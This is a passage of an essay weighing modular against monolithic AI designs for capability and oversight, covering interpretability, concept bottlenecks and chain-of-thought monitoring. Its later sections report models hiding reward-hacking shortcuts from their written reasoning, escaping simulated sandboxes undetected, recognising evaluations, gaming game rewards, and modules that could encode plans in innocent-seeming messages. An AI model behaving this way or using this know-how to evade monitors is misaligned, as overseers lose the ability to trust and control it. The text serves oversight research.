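A single large model has no division of labour designed into it, but it may develop its own. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looks for one in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The study uses 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. In people, different brain networks support these four kinds of thinking.

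Their method finds the neurons that matter for a task:

1. The researchers write pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. They run both problems through the model and record every neuron's activation, the number it outputs. They cover only the neurons in the layers between the attention steps.
3. They multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which estimates how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on that neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for one problem and 0.5 for the other, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.
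4. They keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compare the lists.

Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds. Disabling the top neurons for one task, by replacing their activations with those from the alternative problem, lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind, but only 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds.

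| Neurons disabled | Drop on tasks of the same kind | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly after losing language neurons, whereas losing physical-reasoning neurons led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

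Tasks of the same kind tend to share vocabulary, so the researchers used GPT-2 to check whether similar words alone could explain the groups. GPT-2 is an older and much weaker model that can represent the meanings of words about people and objects but could not solve the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation reduces interference, because if the same neurons handled arithmetic and social reasoning, training that improved one could damage the other.

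This is good evidence of learned specialisation, but the parts are not modules in the engineering sense. Even tasks of the same kind shared only about an eighth of their most important neurons, and the study found no interface that someone could read or replace. The assignment of tasks to brain networks is also partly a hypothesis, because many of these tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. Nor do the results show that specialisation made the models successful, because GPT-2 differs from the six larger models in many ways besides its lack of separate reasoning groups.

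### When designers supply modules and training assigns the work

A designer might try to get the benefits of both approaches by providing empty modules and letting training decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with about 20,000 small models on artificial data. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a label c that selected a rule for combining them:

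y = α꜀ · x₁ + β꜀ · x₂

One rule might add the numbers and another subtract them. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular system had as many modules as rules, so each module could handle a different rule. Each module produced an answer and a weight, and the system added up the weighted answers.

When the researchers assigned each rule to its own module, the system usually performed best, especially with many rules. When the system had to learn the assignment during training, it still beat a single network overall, but often only narrowly. With few rules, the single network did about as well and sometimes better.

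The learned assignments were poor. Some modules did almost nothing while others handled several rules, a problem called *collapse*. One of the study's measures of it is

C = 1 − R · p

where R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least-used one. With four equally busy modules, p is 0.25 and C is 0. If one module does only 5% of the work, C is 0.8. Collapse increased with the number of rules, which is also where a good division would have helped most. Telling the system to choose modules by the rule label alone, and ignore the numbers, reduced the problem without solving it.

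This seems to contradict the findings from large language models partly because Mittal and colleagues set a stricter standard, that each module should match exactly one rule. A language model's neurons can combine in many ways, and the MIT study counted a partial separation as specialisation. In the 2022 study, the researchers also used small models and did not tune their training settings. Together, the results suggest that training can produce a useful division of labour without producing the one a designer has in mind.

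Shukor and colleagues found something similar at a larger scale. Some of their networks were *mixtures of experts*, in which a layer contains several alternative subnetworks and a router sends each token to some of them. Models consistently did worse when the researchers manually assigned image and text tokens to different experts than when the router learned where to send them. The learned routers still created experts that mostly handled images or mostly handled text, particularly in the first and last layers, so the manual split was partly right but hurt performance when enforced everywhere.

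### Merit or investment?

Convolutional networks looked outdated until someone trained good ones with enough data and computation. The same could be true of assembled systems. No developer has reported training a large set of modules with checked intermediate outputs, or a complete agent on LeCun's plan, with as much computation as a leading language model. In most of the defeats in this history, therefore, the competing systems differed in both design and resources.

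There are exceptions. MERLIN was trained for ten times as many steps as the transformer that matched it. The module networks on CLEVR had up to 700,000 example programs that their rivals didn't use, and still performed slightly worse. In Shukor's experiments, designs with and without a separate vision encoder performed equally well with the same compute. None of these results favours hand-drawn boundaries, but each covers only a single ability or one particular boundary, and on SQOOP the right layout clearly helped.

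Unequal funding is least convincing as an explanation for the failure of hand-written knowledge. Ten times as many processors would have run TacAir-Soar's rules faster but would not have added any new ones. A method that cannot become more capable with more computation is flawed, however unfairly funds were distributed. Learned modules could have used more data and computation, so it is impossible to tell from the evidence whether they lost because of their design or because their rivals received more investment.

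### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not consider language models the best illustration of the bitter lesson, though many people do. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agrees that these models use massive computation, but says they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them once useful text runs out. He thinks this would be another case of human knowledge helping at first and holding researchers back later.

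Sutton repeats the point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He objects that their weights do not change while people use them. He also considers training on synthetic data a mistake, because any program that generates it is far simpler than the world. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, adds that experts still have to decide which synthetic data are good.

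Patel replies that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and several systems support this. SIMA 2 began with a language model and then learned new games through practice. AlphaProof had already started from a pretrained model and learned from its own successful proofs. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because a proof can be right without any knowledge of the physical world, but that answer does not cover SIMA 2. However, SIMA 2 relied on other Gemini models to propose tasks and score its attempts, so it was not the independent learner Sutton has in mind.

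Sutton's criticism doesn't support hand-assembled designs, because he wants less human knowledge in AI systems. He would let an agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

### The 2026 case for modules

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for modular design partly on grounds of efficiency. A person would need thousands of years to read the training data of a current language model. Training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, roughly 400 times less. This shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that modules are the reason, because brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways. A trained model can also be copied to serve millions of people, which spreads the energy used in training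 across many users.

Salatiello also argues from the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Salatiello concludes that good assumptions must be specific to a problem, so designers should build specialised modules. But the average includes problems with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve. Real tasks share a lot of structure, and one network with fairly general assumptions can do well on many of them, as language models do.

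Luthra makes the more practical argument that engineers could add a new module without retraining the whole system, and that a failure in one module would not destabilise the others. The first advantage is real, and today's language models have it when engineers connect them to a new search tool or document store. Whether a failure spreads depends on the interface between modules, as the Tempe crash showed.

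Salatiello also argues that the brain's specialised regions may help people learn quickly and adapt to new situations, but concedes that modular systems are hard to design well. Salatiello suggests that designers could use neuroscience to decide which functions should have their own module. The four areas in Han's study also came from neuroscience, but the language models had separated them to some extent without that guidance. This makes specialisation look more important to intelligence, but weakens the case for setting the boundaries between modules by hand.

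## Would assembled systems have been easier to oversee?

Salatiello and Luthra defend modules mainly as a way to build better systems. Others have argued that separate parts would be easier to control, which could justify them even if they performed slightly worse. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system is doing, find its faults, correct them and limit its actions. In the modular cup robot, an engineer can read the object list, test the gripper without the camera, keep the memory module disconnected from the motors and look up the current goal in one place. An engineer can do none of this just by looking at the weights of a single network.

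How much separate parts help depends on the task.

| Task | Do separate parts help? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system represents | Somewhat, if people train and check each part on its own output | Module networks and concept bottlenecks, whose labels were often misleading |
| Locating a fault | Yes, but less than designers hoped | Crash records; an image-captioning system |
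| Repairing it without breaking something else | No clear advantage | The same captioning system; attempts to make language models forget |
| Limiting what the system can do | Yes, but the limits can also surround a single model | Proof checkers; sandbox tests |
| Knowing what it aims at | Possibly | Arguments only, since nobody has built a general agent with a separate goal module |

### Drexler's services

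Drexler made the best-known safety argument for dividing up advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence is a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent with its own goals. For a bridge design, for example, one service might propose structures, another estimate their cost and a third look for weaknesses, while people choose between the results. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep improving without any part rewriting itself.

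Drexler expects that deep learning may remain opaque, so his proposal seeks to control each service by restricting the information and resources it receives, rather than by reading its network. Services can also compete with and check one another, and Drexler argues that collusion between them would be easy to disrupt. People can also separate learning from use, so that the service they run is the same one they tested.

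Drexler says these measures would reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI but not solve it. The services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he calls for more study of when a collection of services might start to behave like one.

Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that the ideas were important but many of the conclusions were doubtful. A summary by Shah (2019), also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, highlights the prediction that services would surpass human abilities before any single general agent appeared. Language models have complicated that prediction, as Drexler has since acknowledged. One general model can translate, write code and plan a project, so the services share a set of weights even when users see them as separate products. Unified agents also appeal to buyers because they can pursue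 a loosely defined task without waiting for people to divide it up, and a safer design does not help much if most developers build unified agents instead.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun's 2022 blueprint addresses a different part of the problem, which is what the agent is trying to do. Its cost module adds up two kinds of term:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

Here s is a predicted state of the world, the IC terms are the fixed drives, the TC terms come from the trained critic, and u and v are weights. LeCun claims that suitable fixed terms would keep the agent within bounds, because any plan that broke those bounds would have too high a total for the agent to choose it.

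Suppose the cup robot can take a fast route that passes close to a child or a slow route that does not. The fast route has a task cost of 2 and a safety cost of 10, for a total of 12. The slow route's total is 5, so the robot takes it. A person can read the safety term and predict this choice, which nobody can do by reading the weights of a monolithic model.

But the fixed term gets its information from learned modules. If perception misses the child, or the world model wrongly predicts that the child will move away, the safety penalty for the fast route drops to 0 and the robot takes it. Planning can also exploit such errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in its simulator.

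The weights are another weak point because the configurator in LeCun's design, which is itself trained, can adjust them to suit the task. If it reduced the weight on safety from 1 to 0.2, the fast route's total would fall to 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, and the system would choose it over the slow one even though nobody had changed the drive.

Writing the drives is also hard. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the blueprint has an unsolved technical alignment problem because nobody knows how to write drives that would reliably make an agent care about people. A minimum distance to keep from a child is easy to specify, but "don't mislead your owner" is not. The blueprint usefully makes the statement of the goal easy to find, but the statement may still be wrong, or the rest of the agent may misinterpret it.

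### Concept bottlenecks

A module's output is useful for oversight only if it represents what its name describes. Subramanian's group had found that modules trained mainly on final answers often did not do the jobs they were named for. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to train the intermediate values on correct labels.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes a design in which one network takes an image and predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen. A second network uses only that list to give the final answer. For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can correct it and get a new grade. In a simulation, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to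 about 0.3.

The system predicted 112 features, such as wing colour, from photographs of 200 bird species. Its error rate in identifying the species was about 20% when the researchers trained both networks jointly and about 24% when they trained them separately. An ordinary network without labelled concepts had an error rate of about 17.5%. Supervised labels therefore reduced accuracy somewhat in this test, and training the two networks separately reduced it further.

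Later studies found that even supervised concepts can carry unlabelled information, a problem called *leakage*. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". A second network then had to use only those two outputs to tell whether a digit was odd or even. It did clearly better than guessing on digits other than 4 and 5, even though the correct value of both concepts for those digits is always "no", which gives no information about whether they are odd or even.

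It could do this because the concepts were probabilities. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the first network might give the 9 a 0.04 probability of being a 4 and the 0 a probability of 0.001. Both round to "no", so a person reading the list would treat them as the same, but the second network can learn that 0.04 usually means an odd digit.

The hidden channel can carry a lot of information. Ten yes-or-no labels can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values, while ten probabilities recorded to three decimal places can take about 10³⁰. Rounding the probabilities before passing them on removes most of this channel, but it also removes real information about uncertainty, which later modules may need. The banana-fetching robot suffered from this loss.

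Margeloiu and colleagues examined in 2021 which parts of an image affected each concept, and found that the influential pixels often did not correspond to what the concept was named after. For example, a network might infer a bird's wing colour from its beak because the two usually occur together in the training pictures. The label would then be correct for familiar species but unreliable for an unusual one.

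Labelled interfaces still have some value despite these results. In both the knee study and the most faithful module networks, people could read and correct intermediate values that no ordinary network provides. But even when the format is readable, the next module may extract different information from it than a person does.

### Reading individual neurons

With a monolithic model, researchers have to find the intermediate values themselves. The simplest approach is to look at single neurons. A neuron in a language model produces one number for each token. Researchers collect the passages where that number is largest and look for what the passages have in common.

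For years this seemed hopeless, because many neurons responded to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers commonly explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and mixes unrelated concepts in each one. They therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, and so studied a substitute for the model.

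In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread much of this evidence. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate halves. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of jobs turned out to be gradual extensions of one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

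Cammarata warns against relying too much on the 90% figure, which depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more direct tests. AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron they tested, and another model used only that description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than distinguishing between similar passages.

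*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

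Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide separate support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's calculations can be described as compactly using neurons as using the units from one widely used kind of substitute network. They also used neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a particular behaviour. Han's group had also found neurons that specialise by type of task.

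Even if each neuron is readable, there are too many for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, the necessary share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, so people would need software to summarise them and would have to trust the summary.

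Other evidence is less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and clearer explanations than individual neurons. Cammarata would probably reply that newer designs are easier to read, since changes to an old image network made nearly all the neurons in its last layer interpretable. More broadly, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good description of a neuron should therefore do better on a trained network than on an untrained one, and predict what happens when someone changes the neuron.

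### Reading what a model writes

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text is the closest thing in a monolithic model to the cup robot's object list. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described it as a unique but fragile opportunity for safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two pioneers of deep learning, endorsed the paper.

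Part of the opportunity comes from a transformer's fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before producing the next token. If it can compute 10 steps in one pass and a problem needs 40, it must write down intermediate results at least three times and read them back. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the same text and stop the agent if it finds a plan to cheat.

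A model's written reasoning is only useful if the model has no incentive to hide things in it. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic test without solving the task, to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this case to explain why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

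If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the unmentioned ones would increase from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the text would see a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

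Subramanian's modules lost their meaning because training largely ignored their outputs, whereas in Google's case training rewarded the model for a misleading output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers avoid training written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, and that they publish standard tests of how readable the reasoning is. Such tests can reveal properties that nobody had noticed. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but that no benchmark for this existed when Google released the model.

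Avoiding direct penalties may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning useful for oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that reading the reasoning helps catch misbehaviour but gives several reasons to expect it to help less in future. Developers may reward shorter reasoning to save money, larger models may need less of it, and models with new designs may not write any.

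The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Models therefore need to write out their steps for fewer problems than before.

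Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it unprompted.

A model's written reasoning is easy to read but may be incomplete. Comparing it with the model's neurons, which are part of the calculation itself but take much more work to interpret, could reveal some omissions. For instance, neurons associated with deception might be active while the text describes an innocent plan. This comparison doesn't require designed modules. Modules have a clear advantage for seeing what a system represents only in fairly small systems whose intermediate outputs people have labelled and checked.

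### Finding and repairing faults

Separate stages gave investigators of the Tempe crash a record of labels and predicted paths, which showed where information had been lost. That case had an unusually clear fault. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied more ordinary failures in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017). Their subject was an image-captioning system with three parts:

1. A detector lists words that might describe the picture, each with a confidence score.
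2. A language model combines the words into many possible sentences.
3. A reranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best.

For a picture of a teddy bear and a cake, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector wrongly listed "blender" with moderate confidence, the language model turned it into an odd sentence, and the reranker ranked that sentence above one about a teddy bear. Fixing any of the three might have prevented the mistake, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

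The researchers therefore asked how much the final captions would improve if a part worked better. They paid people online to correct each part's output by hand, for example by removing "blender" from the list of words. They then ran the remaining parts on the corrected output and had people judge the new captions. This method requires readable interfaces, such as the word list, which a monolithic model doesn't have.

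But the results also showed the limits of treating parts separately. An error could grow, shrink or disappear in later stages, and correcting one part sometimes made the final caption worse. Suppose a detector reports twice as many blenders as there are, and the reranker has learned to give captions that mention blenders lower scores. If engineers fix the detector without retraining the reranker, the system will start to leave real blenders out of its captions.

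Hand-written parts are easier to repair than learned ones, because an engineer can delete one false rule from Soar without changing the others. But a narrow repair does not always work, as Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses suggests.

Repairing a monolithic model usually means more training, which can change unrelated abilities. SIMA 2, for example, became worse at mathematics and science after learning to play games. Removing knowledge is harder still. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Questioning alone would suggest that the repair had worked, even though the knowledge remained in the weights.

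Part of the difficulty is that a model does not store a fact in one place. In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although these neurons mostly represented related concepts. Knowledge in a separate document store is easier to remove, because an engineer can delete the document, but a single model can use such a store just as an assembled agent can.

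Readable boundaries thus help people locate faults, at least when they can rerun the later stages on corrected inputs. Neither the captioning study nor the work on forgetting gives much reason to expect that learned parts of either kind can be repaired safely. Nobody seems to have run the most useful comparison, which would have engineers repair the same fault in a modular and a monolithic system of equal ability and count the new errors.

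### Limiting what a system can do

The cup robot's perception module can output only a list of objects. A wrong list could cause an accident, but the module cannot open the front door or send an email. This limit comes from the connections between programs, so it holds even if nobody understands the network inside the module. Drexler's argument relies mainly on limits of this kind.

They can also surround a monolithic model. A language model only outputs tokens, and ordinary software decides what happens to them. If that software accepts only the command "put" followed by the name of an object, as in the coffee-making robot, the model cannot do anything else. Lean's kernel similarly limits a model by rejecting any proof that does not follow from the rules.

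Such limits weaken as people give a system more useful powers. An agent that writes software needs to create files, run programs and often use the internet. Its developers put it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts its resources, and add a monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and often its written reasoning.

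The institute tested whether models could leave simulated sandboxes without triggering an alarm, using a monitor that saw only the models' actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions, so the strength of the sandbox still mattered.

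Dividing the agent might help here. One module could read untrusted web pages without being able to run programs, while another could run programs without seeing the pages. An attack hidden in a page would have to pass through the interface between them. Very little can pass if that interface allows only a number or a choice from a short list, but if it allows free text, the second module may follow instructions from the page.

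Separation therefore has the best support as a way of limiting powers, because this benefit does not depend on what a network has learned. The protection comes from boundaries that ordinary software enforces, and a boundary that exists only as a pattern of weights, such as the groups of neurons that Han's team found, does not provide it.

### Human text and brain-like drives

Nobody can look up a language model's goals in the way LeCun proposes, so developers infer them from its behaviour, its written reasoning and, increasingly, its neurons. In Part 2 of the Anthropic study, examining neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. That is encouraging, but an undesirable goal that arises by accident might be harder to recognise than a planted one.

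A model's good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere if it can tell that it is being tested. In one of UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Being able to read a system's goal doesn't guarantee that people can predict its behaviour either. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game. The agents received points for hitting targets along the course, a rule anyone could read, and the designers expected this to lead them to the finish. Instead, the boats went round in circles collecting points.

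Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a new, neuroscience-based approach to AI "might be pretty dangerous", contrary to the usual safety case for brain-inspired designs. He thinks companies may have "dodged a bullet" by building their products on human text. A network trained to predict human writing absorbs a rough average of human values, which developers can adjust towards honesty and helpfulness. An agent that learns from its own experience has no such starting point, so its conduct depends on the drives its designers wrote and on what it happened to learn from them.

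Marblestone's argument concerns where an agent's values come from, so it doesn't apply to every modular system. Many language-model agents, for example, have modules built entirely from networks trained on human text. The argument does apply to LeCun's blueprint, which combines fixed drives with learning from experience. If Marblestone is right, the goal in that design could be less safe than a language model's tendencies, even though it is easier to locate.

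The advantage may be shrinking, because developers now also train language models heavily with rewards for passing automatic checks. Google's shortcuts arose in this kind of training. A model can also learn to deceive from human text, since people write about deception and practise it. Marblestone says alignment is probably more tractable in language models, but not solved. No experiment has compared the two kinds of agent at equal ability.

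### An assembled system of equal ability

A fair comparison would set current models against an assembled system that could do what they do. Most comparisons instead set a small, readable system from the 2010s against a large model from the 2020s. The older system is easier to oversee partly because it can do so little. For example, a robot that only fetches bananas has few goals that could be hidden.

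Such a system would almost certainly need large learned modules. Hand-written knowledge could not cover enough subjects, so a module for planning or understanding requests would have to learn from broad data and would end up resembling a language model. Drexler similarly accepts that even a translation service may need extensive knowledge of the world. People would then have to interpret several large networks instead of one. NePTune already has this form. Its program is readable, but each answer inside it comes from a general vision-language model.

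Developers would also be under pressure to train the modules together, since joint training improved the results of both UniAD and the bird classifier. But joint training also gives modules more opportunity to pass unlabelled information, and UniAD's object list could not fully explain its routes. Developers who keep the modules separate to protect their labels may lose performance and customers. They could instead supervise every label during joint training, but they would have to pay for correct examples, and the modules could still pass unlabelled information.

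Waymo's design reduces this conflict because its readable object list is a report on the system's calculation, much like a chain of thought, and information can also pass through the system without going through the list. Engineers can check the list against the real world, for example by confirming that a pedestrian was there. A list of an agent's intentions would be harder to check.

An assembled system made of language models could use ordinary text as its interface, as SIMA 2 does when Gemini Pro gives it instructions. Anyone could read the messages, and software could record them and limit which modules receive them. Such a system would be easier to oversee than a single model whose reasoning stays in its weights, provided the modules needed the messages to do their work. But the messages would be vulnerable to the same training pressure as written reasoning. If developers rewarded the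 modules together for completing tasks and penalised suspicious messages, the modules could learn to communicate the same plan in words that seem innocent.
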